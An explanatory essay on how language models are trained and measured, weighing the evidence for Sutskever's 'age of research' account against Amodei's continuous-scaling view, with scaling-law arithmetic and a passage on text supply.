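# Tinkering, scaling, innovation: the proposed phases of language-model development and the evidence for a shift to new methods

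## How language models are trained and how progress is measured

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Most of what it can do comes from training, an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions improve. These models have become far more capable within a few years, and researchers disagree about why. One view divides the history into phases: researchers first tinkered with many designs, companies then scaled up a single recipe with more text and more computing power, and progress now depends on new research ideas. This three-phase account bundles together four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

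1. The returns from larger pretraining, the first stage of training, have fallen.
2. Recent gains owe more to new methods than to more computing power.
3. The new methods are more than another quantity to scale.
4. General AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, needs ideas nobody has found yet.

Judging them takes some knowledge of how developers make a model, and of what the usual measures of progress capture.

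### From raw text to an answer

In pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token more likely. Large models train on trillions of tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla, built in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

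The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Researchers average this over the text and express it in nats. A model that gives equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.373, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists as the starting value for Chinchilla's vocabulary. A loss of 2 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

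Researchers measure computing effort in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Running one token through a model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute C is therefore about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, this is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

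A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. If the input is a question, the output may be more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In instruction tuning, developers train the model to answer by using a much smaller set of requests with good replies. They usually also train it on comparisons in which raters pick the better of two replies. These steps begin post-training, which includes all training after pretraining.

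The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests that the code must pass. The model attempts each task many times, without a sample reply to imitate. A program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Models that go through enough of this training write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and are called reasoning models. Good practice tasks are expensive. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's data-related costs in the billions of dollars, including the cost of RL environments, the settings in which models practise.

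A model's parameters no longer change when people use it, but the developer can still choose how much computation goes into each answer. At two FLOP per parameter per token, a model of Chinchilla's size needs 7 × 10^13 FLOP for a reply of 500 tokens. If it first writes 19,500 tokens of reasoning, it needs at least forty times as much. The developer can also have the model answer several times and keep the most common answer. This computation is called test-time compute, or inference compute, and the same model can score quite differently on the same exam depending on how much of it is used.

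### The scaling law and its diminishing returns

A developer can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so it helps to know in advance how big to make it and how much text to use. A scaling law is a fitted formula that answers this. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

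L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for using finitely many parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on finitely many tokens. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b (α and β in the original) set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The two penalties make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can reduce.

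How fast does it remove it? With C fixed at 6ND, a larger model has to make do with less text. Raise N by 1% and D must fall by about 1%, which shrinks the first penalty by a percent of itself and increases the second by b percent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

So each penalty is a fixed multiple of the other, and as compute grows both must fall at the same rate, say as C^(−k). For the first penalty to fall that way, N has to grow as C^(k/a); for the second, D has to grow as C^(k/b). But N times D grows as C, so k/a + k/b = 1, and

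k = ab/(a + b)

With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, k is about 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, which removes about 30% of it. A second tenfold increase adds ten times as much compute as the first and removes 30% of what is left, or 21% of the original amount. Halving the reducible loss takes around 90 times the compute.

The law therefore implies diminishing returns, so a company that spends ten times more for a smaller improvement than last time has a result consistent with it. Claim (1) is interesting only if it means more than this. It could mean that the largest models performed worse than the curve predicts, that developers can no longer find as much text as the curve assumes, or that a given fall in loss now brings a smaller gain in useful ability.

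The 2022 numbers were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula, getting exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 and an E of 1.82. The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. With the corrected exponents, ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. The corrected formula gives a model of Chinchilla's size and data a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would therefore lower the loss by about 0.05 nats, and the formula does not relate that reduction to any particular skill.

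Other formulas may fit the data better still. On one published set of training runs, the formula in *Skaling* (2026) has about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to larger models. The practical advice from Hoffmann's team was to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas earlier guidance had favoured mostly larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work reproduced this result, but that 20 is best only for the lowest loss at a fixed training budget. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B had about 1,875 tokens per parameter, which wastes training compute by that standard but yields a small model that takes little compute to run.

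### Compute efficiency gain and effective compute

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by over seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Without this better use of compute, the same gain would have required more of it, and researchers express such improvements in units of compute.

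If the old method needs 3 × 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 10^22, the new method's compute efficiency gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain, so 10^22 FLOP of training with the new method count as 3 × 10^22 FLOP of effective compute. The table applies the 2022 exponents to this example, starting from the old method at 10^22 FLOP.

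| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10^22 | 10^22 | 100% |
| New method | 10^22 | 3 × 10^22 | 84% |
| Old method, ten times the compute | 10^23 | 10^23 | 70% |
| New method, ten times the compute | 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 59% |

This accounting assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, which is false for scale-dependent innovations, methods whose gain grows with the size of the training run. It also combines gains from methods with gains from data. According to Epoch AI's essay, cleaner or better-chosen text lowers the compute requirement just as a better algorithm does. The essay therefore uses the term "software progress" for the total, since "algorithmic progress" fits only the part due to methods. The difference matters a lot for claim (2), because buying better text is not really a research idea.

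Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes training compute even harder to account for. The essay's example is DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. The apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to produce correct answers, and they can get much better at this with no improvement in pretraining loss. Researchers therefore need a measure of capability to compare models across all the stages of training.

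### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The obvious measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, but each benchmark is informative only for a while. Early models score near zero, later ones near 100%, and neither group can then be ranked. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Every model gets a capability and every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, such that

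score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above it should score 73%, and one two units above it 88%. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. Two models need never have taken the same test, provided that other models link their tests together.

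The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues anchored it to one easy benchmark. The published ECI is a rescaled version of the result. On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 2.65.

A single capability score doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a benchmark involving images. The list has separate entries for high reasoning settings, so part of a model's capability comes from test-time compute, but the score doesn't account for the cost of that compute. The index also covers only what benchmarks cover, so it overstates the abilities of models trained with particular benchmarks in mind.

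Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that describing progress as a "big leap" or "hitting the wall" requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. The ECI's equal steps come from the assumed S-curve. The index ranks models well enough, but a bend in its trend line is weaker evidence of a change in the pace of progress than it appears to be.

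### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the long ones, about eight hours' work, is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and for each agent the team fitted

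probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached about 110 minutes.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than the people did. They are also unreliable on tasks of that length, and horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and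 had mixed results on the rest.

Human completion times are also a rough measure. METR timed people who were new to each task, and when it compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make the same fixes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyze a later suite of 228 tasks and note that 29% of them have no valid human timing, only an expert's estimate. They also find that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI. This is an example of Lewis's complaint, since raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

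The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

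By 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR began to warn that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models remained weaker at work that called for judgment, and METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

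That weakness points to the largest omission in the original measure, which included only tasks that a program could score. RL needs automatic scoring too, so the time horizon has mostly tracked the kind of work in which the newest training stage is strongest. Models do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

### Growth and its sources

Both measures can show how fast capability grows, but not why, and discussions of the three-phase account often confuse the two questions. The ECI fit uses neither dates nor training compute, and the time-horizon fit does not use release dates; researchers add the dates when they chart the results. A developer can raise effective compute thirtyfold by using 30 times the hardware with old methods, or three times the hardware with methods ten times as efficient. If the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, the two models should perform alike. Whether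 the trend holds steady or speeds up is therefore not evidence for or against claim (2).

Identifying the sources of progress also requires data on training compute. A 2024 study by Epoch AI used 231 language models and attributed 60–95% of past gains in pretraining performance to more compute and data, and 5–40% to new algorithms. The ranges are wide partly because training budgets grew and methods improved in the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. The study also left out post-training. Gains in reasoning models are even harder to attribute because companies have published too little about the compute they use for post-training.

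## The proposed phases and the competing accounts

The best-known version of the three-phase account comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now heads Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company with no products. He gave it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. Others divide the same history differently or see one continuous process, and the four claims come from these disagreements.

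### Research, scaling, research

Sutskever describes three periods. In the first, from about 2012 to 2020, researchers would "tinker" with designs and hope for an interesting result. GPT-3, OpenAI's first very large language model, and the first scaling laws for such models appeared in 2020. In the second period, from then until about 2025, everyone had a recipe: put more text and more computing power into a bigger network. Companies liked it because they knew roughly what their money would buy, which nobody can promise about research. The third period, he says, is an age of research again, "just with big computers".

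Sutskever supports this with the hardware behind some famous results. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom, ran on two graphics processors. No experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64, which he estimates are equivalent to about two current ones. He argued that people in the 1990s had good ideas but no computers large enough to prove them, whereas by 2025 the computers were large enough and the industry had more companies than ideas. Patel objected that the transformer became dominant only because people kept testing it at increasingly large scales, and Sutskever agreed. This complicates claim (2), that recent gains owe more to methods than to compute, because a method can take little compute to discover but a lot to confirm, which makes it hard to say whether the gains come from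 the method or the compute.

Sutskever gives two reasons why scaling may no longer be enough. The first is that text is finite, and once developers have used it up they must change the pretraining recipe, turn to RL, or find something else, although he had gathered from Twitter that Google had got more out of pretraining with its Gemini models. The second is that he doubts another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He doesn't dispute the scaling law, by which such an increase would roughly halve the reducible loss, but he questions how much that would matter.

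His main reason, though, is that models generalise far worse than people, meaning they carry less of what they have learned over to new situations. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second to have the better career. Models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations. Sutskever suspects that companies, without quite intending it, also pick practice tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. This would explain why a model that scored well on hard tests could introduce a second bug while fixing a first one, and then bring back the first when told about the second, which puzzled him in 2025.

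One reply is that people only seem to learn quickly because evolution had already given them much of what they need. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. The explanation fits mathematics and programming poorly, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people still learn them reliably from few examples. He infers that brains use some general learning principle that machine learning lacks, and that researchers can probably find it, since people are proof that it exists. He adds that there may be an obstacle if neurons do more computation than researchers think.

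This is a decent argument that a better method is possible. It doesn't follow that a worse method, given enough data and computing power, would fail to reach the same abilities.

Sutskever is also less sure about what counts as scaling than his slogan suggests. He said companies had already moved from scaling pretraining to scaling RL, and he had read that some now spent more compute on RL than on pretraining. But he "wouldn't even call it scaling", because the question had become whether the compute could be used more productively. His example is the value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going. In simple RL, the model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. With a value function, it could learn from a mistake much sooner. Sutskever expects this to help, but he says that anything done with a value function could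 also be done without one, just more slowly. That makes it an ordinary gain in compute efficiency, so it can't be the missing idea.

Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The Decoder describes this as walking back his comments, which overstates the change, since he had already told Patel that current methods would continue to improve without becoming "it". However, he had also told Patel they would "peter out", and the two statements are consistent only if the methods can keep improving for a long time without leading where he wants to go.

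Sutskever has a stake in the answer, because SSI would have little chance if progress depended on having the largest computer. SSI has raised $3 billion, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that his rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and split the rest among many projects, and he called SSI "squarely" an age-of-research company. He won't say what he thinks the missing principle is, so outsiders can't judge whether it is promising.

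He had been making a similar case for a year. In November 2024 he told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A month later, in a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, arguing that there is only one internet. He told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, but a year later he called most of that decade an age of research.

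### One process with more to scale

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, interprets the same events as one continuing process. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* says that spending more on training gives smoothly better results, while new methods and better hardware reduce the cost of a given result. He writes that companies at the frontier regularly find small efficiency gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes medium ones of about 2 times, and occasionally one of about 10 times. They put all the savings into training better models, so spending keeps rising. In his account, companies also occasionally change what they scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 they began to scale the RL that produces reasoning models.

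Amodei also divides language-model development into periods, with a boundary about a year earlier than Sutskever's. In his account, the boundary marks when a second thing to scale emerged.

The essay nevertheless contains some of the best testimony for claim (2). Amodei wrote that, because RL was so new, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. If he is right, the first reasoning models owed most of their advantage to a new method, because the extra spending was tiny compared with the tens of millions of dollars that he says it cost to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. He expected this to be temporary, since companies were already working to raise their spending on RL to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

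He also estimated how fast the curve shifts. A 2020 paper from his team had put the effect of better algorithms at about 1.68 times a year, and by 2025 he guessed that the total was about 4 times a year, apparently including hardware and engineering efficiency. Over three years, the first rate makes a given result about 4.7 times cheaper, and the second makes it 64 times cheaper. Dividing the credit between ideas and spending requires knowing where in that range the contribution of methods lies, and the 2025 guess doesn't show this because it covers more than methods.

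Amodei went further in February 2026, in another interview with Patel, published as *Dario Amodei*. He traced his view to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. It holds that progress depends on the amount of compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions for numerical stability, while clever techniques matter very little. He said he had seen little since then that contradicted it. Pretraining was still bringing gains, and Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling" in RL on a wide variety of tasks. Other companies had published results on mathematics contests in which the score rises with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points. Patel pointed out that RL had no publicly known scaling law like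 the ones for pretraining. Amodei gave no figures of his own, so the interview does not show how steep Anthropic's curve is.

The two men interpret the same facts about generalisation differently. Amodei compares RL with the first GPT models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and doing better on such text didn't carry over well to other tasks. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web. He thinks RL is following the same course, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other kinds of task. He concedes that people never see trillions of words, and calls this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. A language model starts from random numbers, so its training may have to replace both evolution and childhood learning, and once trained it adapts well to whatever is in a long prompt.

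Patel asked why, if models can already learn on the fly, companies pay for RL environments that teach them to use particular office programs. Amodei answered that Anthropic's aim was breadth, as it had been with web text, and that nobody was trying to cover every skill. This part of the dispute can be tested, because if he is right, training on a wide enough range of tasks should improve performance on tasks outside that range, and the benefit should grow with the variety. He still had some doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, but was "almost certain" that there was a reliable path to it because he already saw skills carrying over from checkable tasks.

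Amodei has interests of his own, since Anthropic sells the models that this scaling produces. His 2025 essay also argued for tighter American controls on chip exports to China, a policy that makes most sense if chips determine who leads in AI.

### Other ways to divide the history

Both men start their periods in the 2010s or later. *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, a LessWrong forum post by the theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth (2025), starts earlier, with the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1958. About ten years later, a book showed what a single layer of such units could not do. Adding layers solved the problem, but researchers first had to invent backpropagation, the procedure for training them. In 2012, AlexNet used a more elaborate kind of network. The programs that later mastered Go and StarCraft II relied on RL, which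 was notoriously difficult to get working. Wyeth has the impression that each new kind of problem needed new algorithms. Language models then made a further leap with the transformer, which he thinks researchers more or less stumbled on.

Wyeth grants that "blind scaling" contributed a great deal, but argues that insights kept accumulating over decades, sometimes making earlier ones obsolete. He concludes that intelligence is a set of distinct functions, some of which nobody yet knows how to train into a model, such as learning efficiently and continually. On this view, the natural guess is that the remaining functions will take decades. He argued in early 2025 that language models had never done anything important, such as proving a theorem that people cared about, and took this as evidence that something was missing.

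Commenters on the post identified some weak points. One noted that enthusiasm for neural networks had already revived in the 1980s, after the paper that popularised backpropagation, and that this led to important designs in the 1990s, so the long gap in Wyeth's history was partly an artefact. Another, Vladimir Nesov, disputed the inference that distinct functions require distinct insights. Natural selection is a single process with far fewer separate parts than a human mind, yet it produced all of the mind's functions. Scaling one training method might likewise produce functions that nobody designed. Nesov added that planned systems would raise training compute to about 2,000 times GPT-4's by 2028, and that the field had not yet reached 100 times, so it was too early to declare scaling a failure. Wyeth conceded that he may have overstated this part. He has since written that he underestimated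 how far reasoning models could scale, and that he is more convinced that companies can turn money into capability by training transformers.

New methods kept appearing after 2020. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about how long a missing idea might take to find, lists the landmark discoveries behind current models. These include neural networks in the 1950s, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and chains of reasoning in 2024. The last two fall within Sutskever's age of scaling, as does Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and training text.

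Computing power also grew quickly during the age of research. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, bases its boundaries on records of training compute. Before about 2010, the compute used to train notable systems doubled roughly every 20 months. In the early 2010s the doubling time dropped to about six months, and around late 2015 companies began to train a separate class of much larger systems. By this measure the main acceleration came around 2010, at the start of Sutskever's age of research, and no new trend starts in 2020. Patel similarly remarked in the Sutskever interview that the compute used for both experiments and leading systems kept growing after AlexNet. Sutskever's boundary marks a change in what companies believed they were doing, which can happen without a break in the underlying trends.

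David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, divide the history of AI by where the training data comes from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they describe first an era of simulation, in which programs learned by playing games with fixed rules, and then an era of human data, in which language models learned from what people had written. They expect agents in the coming era to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on outcomes in the world. A tutoring agent, for example, might be rewarded according to its pupils' exam results. They cite AlphaProof as an early example, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

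Silver and Sutton agree with Sutskever that human text is running out. But an agent can produce more experience with more compute, so the next era they propose involves both new algorithms and scaling.

Sutton's views don't fully support either side. Amodei says his hypothesis is basically the same as the one in Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat clever designs. Yet Sutton doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. Patel put a version of this objection to Amodei, cautioning that it might not be exactly Sutton's view. The objection is that a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet.

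### The four claims

The first claim, that returns from larger pretraining have fallen, rests on Sutskever's remarks about finite text and the hundredfold increase. Those remarks concern the supply of text and the value of a lower loss, and neither implies that large models performed worse than the scaling law predicted. Amodei rejects every version of the claim.

Sutskever's dates give little support to claim (2). If the age of scaling lasted until 2025, most gains up to that year came from scaling, and new methods should become the main source only afterwards. Someone could therefore accept his phases and still deny claim (2) for every model released before his interview. Amodei's figures on early RL point to an earlier shift, in 2024.

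RL is the test case for the third claim, that the new methods are more than another quantity to scale. The claim can be tested by holding the method fixed and adding compute. If results keep improving along a predictable curve, as Amodei reports for RL, the method has become one more thing to scale, however inventive it was at first. If the curve soon flattens and each further gain requires a new method, the third claim is right. Sutskever leans towards the third claim but says the line is blurred.

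The fourth claim, that general AI needs ideas nobody has found, has the most supporters, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Sutskever's goal is a system that can learn any job as readily as a bright teenager. He argues that a human being is not an AGI (artificial general intelligence, the common name for general AI) by the usual standard, since people lack most knowledge and learn as they go. Amodei's goal is AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything, however it is achieved. Both could be right, because enormous training might produce a system that does nearly all intellectual work but still learns far less efficiently than a person does. That outcome would count against Sutskever under the definition used for claim (4), which concerns the work a system can do.

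Accepting claim (4) doesn't require believing that pretraining has stopped working. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast published on LessWrong, predicts that pretraining will bring further progress, but with steep diminishing returns and without making models generally smarter to the same degree. It also holds that no known line of progress is sufficient for general AI, so it combines claim (4) with a mild form of claim (1).

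| Claim | Sutskever | Amodei | Wyeth in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Lower returns from larger pretraining | Yes, though gains continue | No | Yes, with some doubt |
| (2) Recent gains owe more to methods than to compute | Not for most of 2020–2025 | Perhaps for the first reasoning models | Methods were essential throughout; no division of credit |
| (3) New methods are more than another quantity to scale | Leans towards yes | No | Yes |
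| (4) General AI needs ideas not yet found | Yes | No, with slight doubt about uncheckable work | Yes |

Claim (4) is also about a particular time, though people rarely say which. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* says that around the release of GPT-4, in 2023, some people felt that something more was needed, and that reasoning models and tool use then followed. Those people may have been right at the time. Whether the claim still holds depends on whether those additions were all of the missing ideas or only some of them.

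### Surveys and insiders

The most widely quoted survey on claim (4) appears in AAAI (2025), a panel report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% of all respondents were students. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield general AI. Fortune (2025) reported this result alongside the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. It also noted that company leaders' contrary predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in hardware spending.

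The 76% figure is less reliable than it looks, partly because respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% took those on AI with a physical body, and the chapter on the second theme includes a warning that its respondents were self-selected. If turnout for the questions on general AI was in the same range, the 76% represents somewhere between 110 and 200 people. The wording is also very broad. Someone might answer "unlikely" because they expect money or text to run out, because they think intelligence requires a body, or because they want more symbolic AI, meaning systems that follow explicit logical rules. The last group may well be large, since 61.8% of those answering the reasoning questions estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

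The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so its respondents had seen at most a few months of reasoning models, and it is unclear whether they counted RL as a current approach. The panel listed the need for further breakthroughs in reasoning as an open question.

*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) bears indirectly on the same dispute. It reports the views of 350 foreign-policy experts whom the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked about the world in 2035. Of these experts, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI, and 54% expected that dozens would. Brandt and Segal think this split probably reflects a disagreement over whether scaling laws will hold and keep development expensive, or whether breakthroughs will make it cheap. But the question was about who will have the technology, and respondents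 could expect it to spread simply because models get copied or chips get cheaper. The respondents were also not AI researchers, so the survey adds almost nothing to the evidence on claim (4).

Surveys like these record what a field expects. Insiders can also report on training runs that nobody has published. Amodei's report about RL is valuable for this reason, and a report from Sutskever about pretraining at OpenAI before he left would be too. But Sutskever is an outsider on recent practice, and he cited what people say on Twitter as his source for both the improvement in Gemini and the amount of compute going into RL. Neither man says how much of a particular model's improvement came from its methods. Measuring that takes controlled comparisons or detailed records.

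Since both have a financial stake in the answer, their remarks that go against their interests deserve extra weight. Sutskever accepts that scaling will keep producing better models, and Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people do and that he can't fully explain why. They agree on these two points, but neither settles claim (4). Some of their peers don't take a side. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that "it's hard to know what we need", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that the company puts about half of its effort into scaling.

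## Returns from larger pretraining runs: predictions and records

Claim (1), that the returns from larger pretraining have fallen, can mean three different things:

- A larger model does worse than the scaling law predicts.
- It does as well as predicted, but the gain costs too much, either in absolute terms or compared with other ways of getting it.
- Its loss falls as predicted, but the lower loss no longer brings much useful ability.

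A developer can check fairly easily whether a large run did worse than predicted. It extends the loss curve from its small runs and compares the prediction with the large run's actual loss. OpenAI published such a comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, and runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute had predicted the final loss accurately.

Whether the gain from a larger pretraining run is worth its cost depends on what else the money could buy. If researchers discover a cheaper way to improve models, larger runs become a poor purchase, even though they deliver the same gains as before.

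Loss is only loosely related to usefulness because it is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a calculation is correct, and a larger model raises the probability of these tokens from 10% to 90%. The larger model can do calculations that the smaller one usually fails, but its average loss is only about 0.002 nats lower. A model can also lower its loss without becoming more useful, for example by getting better at predicting an author's favourite phrases.

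Companies may also keep models small because they lack chips or time, or because a big model would cost too much to run for millions of users. None of these reasons implies that returns have fallen, but outsiders can't distinguish them from falling returns just by seeing that the next model isn't much larger.

### The supply of text

Sutskever argues that pretraining as people knew it will end because there is only one internet. According to Longterm Wiki's article *Epoch AI*, the group estimates the stock of high-quality text at 300 trillion tokens, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032.

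At the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's team recommended, training compute in FLOP is 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. A run of 10^27 FLOP would therefore need about 58 trillion tokens. Training on all 300 trillion tokens once would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, over a thousand times the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP that outsiders estimate for GPT-4.

The margin is smaller for the designs that companies now favour. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, called active parameters, so a model can have far more parameters for the same compute. Such models seem to need more text per active parameter. A commentator on *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that 240 tokens per active parameter might be best when one parameter in 32 is active. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens are enough for only about 2 × 10^27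 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forecast on the same forum, assumes that the largest models of 2026 have enough text, but that a 2028 model of 2 × 10^28 FLOP will need 4.5 times as much as is available. If these guesses from one forum are roughly right, the shortage hardly affected the runs of 2025 and 2026 and will start to matter with the next ones.

Developers can also use the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly repetition loses its value, using about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. In their formula, U tokens of text that a model reads once and then R more times are worth

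U × (1 + K × (1 − e^(−R/K)))

tokens of fresh text, with K at about 15.4. Four passes over the text are worth 3.7 passes' worth of new text, so the loss is slight. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4.

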